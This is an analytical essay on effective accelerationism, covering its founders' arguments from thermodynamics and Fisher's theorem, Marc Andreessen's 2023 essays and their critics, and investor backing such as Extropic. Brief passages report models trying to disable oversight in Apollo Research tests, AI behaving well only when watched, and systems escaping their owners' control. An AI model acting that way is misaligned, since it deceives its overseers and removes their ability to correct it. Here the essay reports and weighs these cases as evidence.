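According to the LessWrong critique, England's derivation is sound but predicts little. The theory requires an outside source of energy that does work on the system. A pond and the Earth each have one, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the theory does not cover it. Even where the theory applies, the amount of energy dissipated reveals little about whether life will appear. Sunlight that misses a tree warms the soil and becomes heat anyway, so the tree barely changes the total. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much nearer the Sun, and it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of solar energy without any life. Predicting which planet will produce life still requires studying its chemistry. Supporters of e/acc can best answer this by claiming only that life and economies are the sort of thing that energy flows can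 produce under the right conditions. Few people would disagree with that claim, but it has no implications for policy.

### From organisms to markets

From step 4 onward, the argument is about minds and institutions, and it relies on analogy instead of physics. The founders describe civilization as a "meta-meta-organism" of competing companies, states and other groups. In their account, resources flow to the groups that are useful to the whole, so the whole adapts to its environment without anyone directing it. They acknowledge in a footnote that Land had already treated capitalism as a form of intelligence.

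In diyhpl.us's transcript of the March 2023 Space with Andreessen, Jezos presents this as career advice. He says an engineer crushed by bureaucracy at a large company can quit and build something, and the techno-capital machine will reward him for whatever useful work he does. His model is Elon Musk, who worked out what civilization would need over the long term, such as access to space and electric cars, and got rich by supplying it.

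The comparison is partly sound, since prices pool information and firms that use resources badly tend to shrink. But a market rewards what people with money will pay for, which only partly overlaps with what is useful to civilization. A factory that pollutes a river can be profitable if the people downstream cannot charge it for the damage. Economists call such costs externalities, and they are the standard reason for regulating even a well-functioning market. The founders use "utility" to mean energy, usefulness and value in general, which makes the problem hard to see.

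Their case against central control is stronger and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. The *Notes* argue that officials reason from simple models, which cover the consequences of a rule only one or two steps ahead, while an economy is chaotic. Officials also see only part of the economy, and information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Total surveillance would not help, because somebody would still have to reduce the results to a model that people can understand. A hierarchy also fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about dispersed knowledge in 1945, and many economists accept it as a reason detailed planning fails.

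In the Space, Jezos used the pandemic as his example. China set one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones, and he thought the United States had therefore found a good compromise sooner and done less damage to its economy. He gave no figures, and his comparison leaves out deaths, but his general point that people can learn more from fifty experiments than from one is reasonable. Bayeslord added that rules might work for tomorrow or next week, but called it "laughable" to think anyone could write rules to steer civilization over thousands or millions of years.

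This shows less than the founders wanted, because many rules do not require a model of civilization. A government can ban lead in gasoline knowing only that lead poisons children. Also, if the effects of slowing AI down are unforeseeable, so are the effects of speeding it up, which is what e/acc recommends. The founders would answer that they do not need to foresee the effects, since an adaptive system detects and corrects its mistakes. They supported this claim with a theorem about variety.

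### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means the average number of offspring, and its variance is a measure of how much fitness differs among members of the population.

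Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half has 1.2. The mean is 1.1. Each half differs from the mean by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one generation, the fitter type has grown from 50 percent of the population to about 54.5 percent, and the mean has risen to about 1.109. That is a rise of about 0.009, which is the variance divided by the mean. A more varied population improves faster, and a uniform one does not improve at all:

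| Population | Mean fitness | Variance | Rise in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 1.0, half at 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

The founders conclude that a society should encourage variety "in all variables" and avoid regulation that suppresses it. In the Space with Andreessen, Jezos extended the theorem to companies, cultures and products. He also accused people who want to slow AI of trying to kill variance so they can control the result.

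Fisher's theorem is narrower than that, because it covers only differences in fitness that parents pass on to their offspring and isolates the effect of selection while the environment stays the same. Companies do copy one another, but loosely, and a new technology changes the environment. Selection also reduces variance. Once the fitter type in the example makes up 90 percent of the population, the variance has fallen to 0.0036 and mean fitness rises by only 0.003 per generation. Something has to supply new variety, and most new variants are worse than what they replace. A market can tolerate this because the failures are usually small and separate, as when a restaurant closes and its owners lose their money but the restaurant next door stays open.

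The theorem does not rule out a failure that everyone shares. If a new variant with a fitness of 1.5 replaces 1 percent of the population with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, the variance increases to about 0.0115, and the mean rises by about 0.0104 per generation instead of 0.009. By the founders' standard this is an improvement. But suppose the variant also has a 5 percent chance in each generation of malfunctioning and killing the whole population, including those who never adopted it. The population then has about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty generations, and if it does, the variant will make up more than half of it. The chance of surviving fifty generations is about 8 percent.

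Selection cannot remove a variant whose failure kills everyone, because selection works on differences between those who have a trait and those who do not. Until it fails, such a variant looks like the best competitor. Variety is safe to encourage when a bad variant harms mainly itself and others survive to learn from it. The dispute over AI is largely about whether the failure of an advanced system could kill everyone, and no theorem about variance can settle that.

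Jezos half-conceded the point in the same conversation. More variance meant "more potential for downside, sure", he said, but also more potential for upside. This assumes that the upside can offset the downside, as gains offset losses in a portfolio of startups. An investor can lose everything on nine companies and still do well if the tenth makes a fortune, but a population that dies out in any one generation gets no benefit from the good ones.

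Bayeslord had a better reply, which he called "alpha dissipation" (investors use "alpha" for an edge over the rest of the market). He argued that concentrating powerful models in a few laboratories is itself a risk to everyone. The gap between those systems and everyone else's defenses keeps growing, and so does the reward for any criminal or government that builds or steals one. If the models spread early, banks, hospitals and ordinary users adapt gradually, and no single step is catastrophic. The argument is persuasive for dangers like fraud or hacking, where defenders can learn from each attack. It is weaker where attack is much easier than defense, or where the first failure is too large to learn from. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc later addressed this difference by proposing to speed up defensive technologies first.

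### The "will of the universe"

The founders move from description to advice when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which means leaning into a thermodynamic bias toward greater and smarter civilizations. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are do not by themselves imply how they ought to be, so an argument about what people should do needs a value among its premises. The LessWrong critique makes the same objection with the example of infant death, which was natural for most of human history but which nobody feels obliged to preserve. It adds that if the bias were as strong as the founders suggest, people would have no choice about following it, and advising them to do so would be pointless.

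The *Notes* are easier to defend than the slogan because several of their points are conditional. "If one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", the founders write, then staying attached to the human form is counterproductive. Elsewhere they say that to maintain life and intelligence, we should look for energy beyond the solar system. Read this way, e/acc starts from a value, the growth of intelligence, and uses physics only to choose the means. It therefore avoids Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is". But the value itself then needs a defense, and someone who cares more about the people now alive has no reason to adopt it.

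They also argue that groups with more intelligence will gain an advantage and be "naturally statistically favored", so anyone who holds back will lose to someone who does not. This prediction gives a reason to act only to those who want to win. It is a fairly good reason for one company or country on its own, but a poor one for all of them together, because none would fall behind if they all slowed down. Whether they could agree to do so depends on politics rather than thermodynamics.

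Jezos gave a more personal reason in the Space with Andreessen. He said physics had once led him toward nihilism, because the eventual heat death of the universe seemed to make everything pointless. Understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of it. He also said that friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that he wanted to spread a culture of positivity. This explains why the cosmic story mattered to him, and probably why it appealed to others, but it isn't evidence that the story is true.

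The universe's supposed "will" also changes during the argument. The second point of the *Notes* says the universe favors matter that turns free energy into entropy, but when the founders later describe the "will of the universe", civilizations are turning free energy into "utility". The physics is only about entropy, and if entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to pursue it. Almost all the entropy in the observable universe is in its outer horizon and black holes, with far less in stars and gas. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* estimates that throwing a supply of nutrients into any realistic black hole would create more entropy than feeding it to bacteria for any number of generations. The founders instead want intelligent life to flourish, which is a respectable goal, but they cannot cite the second law of thermodynamics in support of it.

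### Minds that need not be biological

Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology. The founders went further, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They attribute the stronger position, post-humanism, only to "parts of e/acc", and name Jezos as an example. He reasons that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, that bodies like ours are badly suited to going there, and that consciousness will therefore have to move to another material to spread to the stars. The founders say that working directly on that transfer is one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilization.

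It is unclear who would make the journey. The sentence could mean that people copy their minds into machines, so that today's humans in some sense go along, or that people build new machine minds, then die out and are replaced by them. The founders do not choose between these readings, and critics who accuse them of welcoming human extinction rely on the second. A more charitable reader could say that the founders expect humans and machines to prosper together and merely decline to say that only humans count.

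Their reassurance about replacement depends on a claim about consciousness. They suggest that it appears once an intelligence passes a certain scale, and that "zombie" systems, which are intelligent but feel nothing, would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. If so, whatever won the competition would at least have experiences and could benefit from existing. They give no evidence for this claim, and the scientific question is still open. Evolution did produce conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful to them or a by-product of something useful, but engineers may be able to produce the same abilities without it.

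The founders also argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. That is true, but it is the view of the species that survived. Most of our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct, and it would be odd to expect a Neanderthal to accept that outcome because it was good for intelligence in general. The founders compare concern for the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. The comparison does not quite work, because wanting one's children to survive is a preference, not a factual mistake like geocentrism.

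### Alignment as something the market supplies

The founders still said, in the Spaces of March 2023, that they had nothing against alignment work. They opposed a small group deciding for everyone else how AI systems should behave. In the Space with Andreessen, Jezos said "Stop neutering your models" as he called for an end to censorship and to rules about who could build what.

The conversation contains the outline of an alternative, in which alignment would be a matter of trial and error, much like making any other product reliable. Jezos noted that developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, have to distribute it widely to collect enough data. He expected companies to train many specialized models on their own private data, and communities of developers to try far more variations than a couple of hundred researchers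 in San Francisco could. Users would keep the models that served them and drop the others. Masad objected to planning alignment in advance at all. He cited the physicist David Deutsch's view that a true AGI would be a moral being, and said that designing one as a prisoner or slave might be immoral.

Trial and error improves many things about AI systems. Users notice when a chatbot is rude, refuses a harmless request, or writes code that does not run, and they complain or go elsewhere. It helps much less with failures that users cannot see, such as a system that behaves well because it can tell that people are watching. People who worry about AI risk mostly worry about failures like that, and about ones that leave no chance to try again. The founders answered with what they called "faith" in the adaptation process. The *Notes* contain no rule for what to do if the growth of intelligence conflicts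 with human interests.

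## Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who talked with Jezos and Bayeslord on Twitter in March 2023, published two essays later that year that brought the case for acceleration to a much larger audience. *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a response to people who fear AI, appeared on 6 June on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed on 16 October and covers technology in general. He did not use the name "e/acc" in either essay, but he included two of the movement's founders in the manifesto's list of heroes.

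Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). His links show whom he had in mind. One goes to the news that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about AI, and another to a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to halt large AI training runs worldwide and to be willing to bomb data centers that broke the ban.

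### Five fears and his answers

Andreessen begins by arguing that human intelligence produced medicine, music and machines, so adding machine intelligence should improve nearly everything people do. He predicts that every child will have a tutor with infinite patience, every scientist an assistant, and every general a better adviser, which he expects to make wars less bloody. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay, objected that intelligent people also invented weapons, and that nations at war typically want to kill a lot of people.

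The first of the five fears is that AI will kill everyone, which Andreessen calls a "category error". Animals fight to survive because evolution favored the ones that did. A computer program has no such history, so in his view it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The point about evolution does remove one reason to expect machines to be aggressive. But a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because its developers built it to choose winning moves. The AI safety field's worry about unintended goals does not depend on the machine being alive.

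Replies to the June essay concentrated on this passage. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from another investment firm, Point Nine, complains that Andreessen psychoanalyzed his opponents and spent only a sentence or so on the danger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people can build something without being able to control it, since the engineers behind Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits but as mere code when he dismisses its dangers.

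Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific because nobody has said what would disprove it. It was reasonable to ask for a test in 2023, though his own claim that AI will never have goals of its own is no easier to test. Researchers have since tested parts of the fear. In December 2024, for example, Apollo Research reported that several leading models sometimes tried to switch off their oversight when told to pursue a goal at all costs. This shows that experiments can provide relevant evidence, though it does not show that AI will kill anyone.

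The second fear is that AI will damage society by spreading hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen compares the demand for "aligned" AI to the pressure on social media companies to remove posts, which he says he saw up close. He accepts that every platform must ban some things, such as child pornography, but thinks that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, governments and activists will keep pressing it to remove more. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he does not want a small group of coastal professionals deciding what it may generate.

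This is a serious argument about power, and people who favor content moderation have reason to consider it too. It also undercuts Andreessen's first answer, because a machine that controls everything calls for more caution than a toaster does. He is also wrong about the history of the word "alignment". He says it recently became the term of people who worry about social harms, but people who feared catastrophe had used it for years.

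On jobs, the third fear, Andreessen invokes the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to make. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers compete for them and wages rise. He notes that people predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

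This is a good account of machines that do part of a job, but it works less well for the case he takes up next, in which machines replace all existing labor. He says prices would then fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI for new industries as fast as they could. But if software can do a new job for a dollar an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. In the manifesto he adds the principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle explains why people would still have work, but it does not guarantee that they could live on the pay.

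The fourth fear is that the owners of AI will take all the gains. Andreessen replies that a greedy owner will sell to as many customers as possible, "all 8 billion of us", and will keep cutting prices to reach them. His example is Elon Musk, who used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars, and became the richest man in the world. Many more people can now buy an electric car, which supports Andreessen's argument about access, but the fortune Musk made by selling to the mass market counts against his argument about wealth. Andreessen attributes inequality instead to housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments keep new technology out.

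Andreessen agrees with the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thinks banning AI would be hopeless because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source code, and only a world government that monitored every computer could enforce the ban. He proposes instead to prosecute crimes under existing laws and to use AI for defense, such as cryptographically signing genuine videos so that viewers can spot fakes. Andreessen also mentions bioweapons, but his proposal, like Bayeslord's case for spreading models early, is more convincing for fraud. Jacobs asked who would build these defenses if not the government, which Andreessen wants to keep from regulating AI.

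### Baptists, bootleggers and cultists

Before he answers the fears, Andreessen explains why people voice them. He borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in the 1980s that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans, while the bootleggers made money because they faced less competition.

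Andreessen's AI "Baptists" are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster. His "bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few large companies and kept out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers supported it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks grew much larger after it passed. He does not show that the law made them grow, or that they are as likely to fail now as they were in 2008.

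The suspicion had some basis. Three weeks before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. A license costs a startup proportionally more than it costs a company like OpenAI. Andreessen does not name Altman or any other bootlegger. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he says he tries not to mention specific companies because his firm is a regulated investment adviser.

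The scheme helps predict who will lobby for a rule, but it cannot show whether the rule is good. Drug companies benefit from tests that small rivals cannot afford, but those tests also keep some dangerous drugs off the market. The scheme also applies to opponents of regulation, since investors in AI startups have money at stake too. Jacobs complained that Andreessen never examines his own motives.

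Andreessen extends the label to people paid by universities, think tanks and activist groups to study AI risk. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic is "probably a Bootlegger". Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence and found that it led to Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen gives two more explanations for sincere believers in AI risk. The first is that some scientists exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem important, as John von Neumann suspected Robert Oppenheimer of doing after the atomic bomb. The second is that others belong to a cult. He copies a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will transform society, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. Some people in the field do expect AI to end the world or perfect it, so the comparison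 is partly right. But he complains that the believers' theory is hard to disprove, and his own has the same problem. He treats experts who share the fear as people the cult has "pulled in", so he counts their agreement as evidence of the cult's reach rather than of a danger.

### China and the five-part plan

Andreessen calls one danger greater than all the others, which is that China will achieve "global AI dominance" before the United States and its allies do. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to export that model through its phone networks, loans and consumer apps. He takes his answer from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." His plan has five parts:

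1. Big AI companies may build as fast as they can, but the government must not protect them from competition.
2. Startups may do the same, with neither government obstacles nor government help.
3. Open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments work with companies to use AI for defense, and against problems such as disease and malnutrition.
5. Companies, scientists and governments together drive Western AI to dominance, including inside China.

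The third part, on open models, conflicts with the fifth, on competition with China. A model that anyone can download is also available to Chinese companies and the Chinese army. Andreessen could answer that openness speeds up American developers more than it helps their rivals, but he does not make that argument. The fifth part also gives governments a large role, even though Andreessen deeply distrusts them. Jezos and Bayeslord had argued that officials cannot see far enough ahead to steer a technology, but Andreessen wants officials to help win a technological race.

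Andreessen's case for racing depends on his first answer. The country that builds an advanced system first gains an advantage if the system cannot escape its owners' control. Otherwise, that country may only be the first to have an accident. A supporter of the race could reply that Chinese developers would take less care, so it is safer for Americans to lead. Patel accepted that this carelessness was much of the harm in China getting there first, but it is a reason to work on alignment, which Andreessen had dismissed.

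### The manifesto, part by part

Andreessen argues with opponents in the June essay, while *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is closer to a creed. It has fifteen headed parts, and its length is 5,221 words according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe". In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), he calls the manifesto an "apostolic credo" for a religion of progress.

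In the opening parts, "Lies" and "Truth", Andreessen says people are constantly told that technology takes their jobs and threatens their future, when in fact it built their civilization. He makes his main economic argument in "Technology". An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources, or finding better ways of doing things. He says populations are falling in rich countries and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever. This is close to what most economists believe about long-run growth, but he is wrong to suggest that the world's population "may already be shrinking". It had passed eight billion the previous November, according to the United Nations, and was still rising.

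Andreessen then lists problems that inventions solved, including hunger (the Green Revolution), isolation (the internet) and pandemics (vaccines). Governments and charities paid for much of this work. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and the Pentagon funded the network that became the internet. Andreessen says that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research, which is fair, but he leaves out the governments and charities that chose to spend it on research.

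"Markets" rests on Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine", in which high prices attract entrepreneurs, who then bring prices down. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. The figure is an average, so some people can still lose a lot, such as workers whose skills a machine makes worthless. His claim that markets prevent monopolies and cartels is harder to accept, since companies in free markets form cartels when nobody stops them.

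In "The Techno-Capital Machine", Andreessen takes up Nick Land's phrase but uses it optimistically. Land expected the machine to do away with humanity, whereas Andreessen calls it perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that it works for us. He also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Like Swarthy in the first e/acc newsletter, he wants people to push a process that he also says never ends.

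The next parts concern the machine's two inputs, intelligence and energy. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects an "intelligence takeoff". He wants to bring everyone up to "the energy consumption level we have" and then multiply that by 1,000, using nuclear fission and later fusion. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 9.5 kilowatts. On a rough calculation, eight billion people each using 1,000 times as much would release about 60 percent as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by about 30°C even if no power station emitted any carbon. People could use that much energy only by moving most of the activity off the Earth.

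Andreessen argues that cheap intelligence and energy lead to "Abundance", in which most goods cost as little as pencils and the population reaches 50 billion or more. He then denies that he is a utopian. He follows the economist Thomas Sowell in taking people as they are and testing ideas by results. This denial seems inconsistent with his wish to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". He also describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagrees on both points in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

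The tone changes in "Becoming Technological Supermen" and "Technological Values", where Andreessen praises conquest, aggression and strength along with courage and free inquiry. One passage calls technology a violent assault on unknown forces, adapting what the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti said of poetry in his *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909.

The section titled "The Enemy" drew the most criticism. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He then describes a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, which he says operates under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse off online platforms), "tech ethics" and "risk management". His other enemies include central planning, monopolies, universities he considers detached from reality, and the precautionary principle,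 which requires people who want to introduce something new to show first that it is safe. He says the principle was invented to block civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution.

The list groups very different activities together. An environmentalist who wants the economy to shrink opposes growth, but a researcher who works on existential risk may want growth to continue for a billion years, and a company's risk manager mostly wants the company to stay in business. In June, Andreessen had accused people who feared AI of panic, greed and cultishness. In October, he listed their concern among about a dozen names for a single hostile campaign, and offered to help the people it had "captured" escape their pain.

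### What he took from e/acc and what he left out

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work readers should consult in place of footnotes. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical by first name and the @ sign sorts ahead of the letter A. The third entry is @PessimistsArc, an account that collects old newspaper stories of panic about new inventions. The list also includes Land, but not Swarthy and Jayden, who founded e/acc with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

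404 Media also sees a connection in the language, since Andreessen, who had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, likewise divides the world into people who accelerate and people who slow things down. This is good evidence that he sympathized with the movement, but weaker evidence that he got his ideas from it. He could have taken the idea of the market as a form of intelligence from Hayek, accelerating returns from Ray Kurzweil and the techno-capital machine directly from Land, all of whom he credits. The most likely direct borrowing is a line about "embracing variance", because Jezos had explained the value of variance to him at length in March.

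| | The founders' *Notes* (2022) | Andreessen's manifesto (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Why accelerate | Physics favors the growth of intelligence | Growth makes people's lives better |
| Markets | A form of intelligence | A form of intelligence |
| Variety | An argument from Fisher's theorem | One line in a list of values |
| Humans | No special loyalty to biological life | The machine works for us |
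| Nations | Competing "meta-organisms" | America and its allies should be strong |

Andreessen leaves out the thermodynamics, including entropy, free energy, dissipative adaptation and the "will of the universe", and when he writes about energy he means electricity and fuel. He also drops the suggestion that consciousness might move to machines. His case is therefore easier to accept for anyone who cares mainly about people, and objections to the founders' physics do not apply to it. But the founders at least tried to explain why the process tends toward intelligence and flourishing, while Andreessen mostly extrapolates from the last three hundred years. That history is good evidence about technologies such as looms and electric motors, but weaker evidence about machines that might outthink their owners.

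### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

In the part on intelligence, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The first claim is empirical, and a version of it is quite plausible. AI may help to find drugs and prevent car crashes, and if those benefits arrive a year late, some people will die who would have lived. Economists make the same criticism of slow drug approvals. Delaying a good drug can kill people just as approving a bad one can, but nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay.

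Murder requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI down intend to save lives. Andreessen might say that results matter more than intentions. By that standard, if accelerationists rushed the development of a system that killed people, and a slower approach would have prevented those deaths, that would be a form of murder too. The accusation does not show which policy would kill fewer people, and Andreessen does not estimate the deaths on either side.

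An example with invented numbers shows why the estimates matter. Suppose that delaying AI by a year leads to one million deaths, but that developers use the year to make their systems safer, which lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Since about eight billion people are alive, the lower risk saves eight million lives on average, which is seven million more than the delay loses.

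Other numbers reverse the result:

| Lives that a year's delay costs | Fall in extinction risk (percentage points) | Lives saved on average | Fewer deaths on average with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 8 million | Delay |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.8 million | No delay |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 8 million | No delay |
| 10 million | 1 | 80 million | Delay |

If a delay leads to one million more deaths, the two sides balance when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a year's delay could lead to at most about 60 million more deaths, even if AI could end death entirely. The delay would then have to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points for the two sides to balance. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction could easily believe that a year of safety work would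 achieve this. Andreessen thinks the chance is zero, and anyone who shares that view would consider every delay a pure loss.

The table counts only people who are now alive. Including future generations, as Nick Bostrom does, would favor delay far more strongly, but it would also make the answer depend even more on a probability that nobody can measure. Delay could also increase the danger. If American laboratories stopped and less careful ones caught up, the risk would rise, and a pause would lead to more deaths both by delaying AI's benefits and by making AI more dangerous. This is the best argument available to Andreessen, and it comes from his June essay, not from the passage about murder.

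The harm from a delay also depends on what is delayed. The best-known proposal, an open letter in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It would not have affected existing medical software. Andreessen has since given another reason to think the harm might be modest. He says in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. If hospitals and regulators take years to adopt a new model anyway, getting it six months later may cause few deaths. He would presumably reply that those institutions should speed up too.

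### Critics and defenders of the manifesto

Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism", meaning that it combines a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's optimism about the future. The blog post *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) reproduces much of Klein's column. Klein agreed that regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, but noted that the industry had struggled in countries with very different rules. He asked why Andreessen ignored the rapid progress of solar, wind and batteries, and suspected it was because public policy had helped bring it about, which would make heroes of the people Andreessen casts as villains. His main objection was that new technology needs public trust, and that a writer who treats so much of society with contempt will turn people against growth.

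Axios made a narrower version of this criticism. It argued that the manifesto's passages on saving lives would, on their own, have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself, but that Andreessen weakened the case by adding his list of enemies. Sam Bankman-Fried was on trial for fraud that month, and witnesses were describing what happens when a company ignores risk management and ethics. Andreessen's own firm has a written code of ethics, and Meta, where he sat on the board, employed many people in trust and safety. Axios accepted that he had put the terms on his list in quotation marks to signal that they were fine ideas taken too far, but feared that less scrupulous people would use the manifesto as an excuse to ignore them.

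Others objected to the people on Andreessen's list of saints. Vice attacked him for including Marinetti, whom it called an architect of fascism. Marinetti had helped write the Italian Fascists' first program in 1919. The charge is weaker because the list is politically mixed. It also includes Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his old age warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race, the kind of concern that Andreessen lists among his enemies. *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* argues instead that Andreessen's ideas were out of date, as if it were 1993 again. Farrell's title, "The religion of the engineers", is itself a criticism. Hayek used the phrase disparagingly for the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French thinker who hoped to organize society scientifically.

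The disagreement had more than two sides. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that people who wanted to restrict AI and people who wanted no limits both believed it would determine the fate of civilization. A third group, many of them academics, dismissed both views as hype. Others wanted faster technological progress without the manifesto's list of enemies. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) describes an effort within the industry to rescue techno-optimism from the manifesto, and Vitalik Buterin published his own version a month later.

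Andreessen's admirers thought the bluntness was useful. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with a couple of disagreements. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he says people needed an "uncompromising blast" of enthusiasm after the gloom of the 2010s, and then restates techno-optimism in his own words. James Pethokoukis, who had just published the book *The Conservative Futurist*, says in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he has yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagrees with.

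The essays make a better case than the list of enemies suggests. People notice the harm a new technology does but rarely the harm of not having it, so public debate tends toward caution. Countries that built fewer nuclear reactors, for example, burned more coal, and the smoke killed people. A writer who wants to correct that bias may do better with a rallying cry than a balanced review, and few people read manifestos for their estimates. This justifies the exaggeration and the missing footnotes, but not the accusation of murder, which should be supported by a count of the deaths.

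## What venture capitalists supplied

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and profit if the companies grow, gave the cause of acceleration more than Andreessen's essays. Several endorsed e/acc by name. Some of them, along with other investors, put money into Extropic, the chip company that Guillaume Verdon founded while posting as Beff Jezos. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, later spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. As far as anyone has shown, the movement itself received only the endorsements, though critics often describe all of this as backing e/acc.

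### Endorsements from investors and founders

Andreessen was at first not sure he was a full effective accelerationist. He said so when Masad asked him in the March 2023 Space how he had come to accelerationism, and he invited the founders to judge. According to diyhpl.us's rough transcript, he called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists, left or right, wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he just wanted more growth. He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s, and that politics without growth becomes a fight over who gets what.

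Andreessen already had his own position and checked whether the e/acc label fit it. By September he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, and so did Garry Tan of Y Combinator. Andreessen had more than a million followers, many times the audience of any of the movement's founders. Tan's example may have mattered more to young engineers, because thousands of them apply to his incubator each year. Tan's use of the tag showed them that an important investor was not embarrassed by e/acc.

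Endorsing the movement, unlike buying shares, risked no money, and some apparent endorsements were only banter. Sam Altman once told Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he also favored licensing the most powerful models.

### Extropic and its chips

Verdon founded Extropic in 2022. The company announced its first large funding round on 4 December 2023, three days after *Forbes* identified him as Jezos. Extropic (2023) said it had raised $14.1 million in a round led by Steve Jang and his firm, Kindred Ventures. Those who invested their own money included Tan, Masad, the former Coinbase executive Balaji Srinivasan and Tobias Lütke, head of the online shopping company Shopify. The announcement also used the movement's vocabulary to promote the company, calling the funding a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine".

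Andreessen Horowitz is not on the list. The list is incomplete, ending with "several others" for firms and "many more" for individuals, but there is no public sign that the firm took part. People who assume that Andreessen financed Verdon's company are probably confusing his praise for Jezos with an investment.

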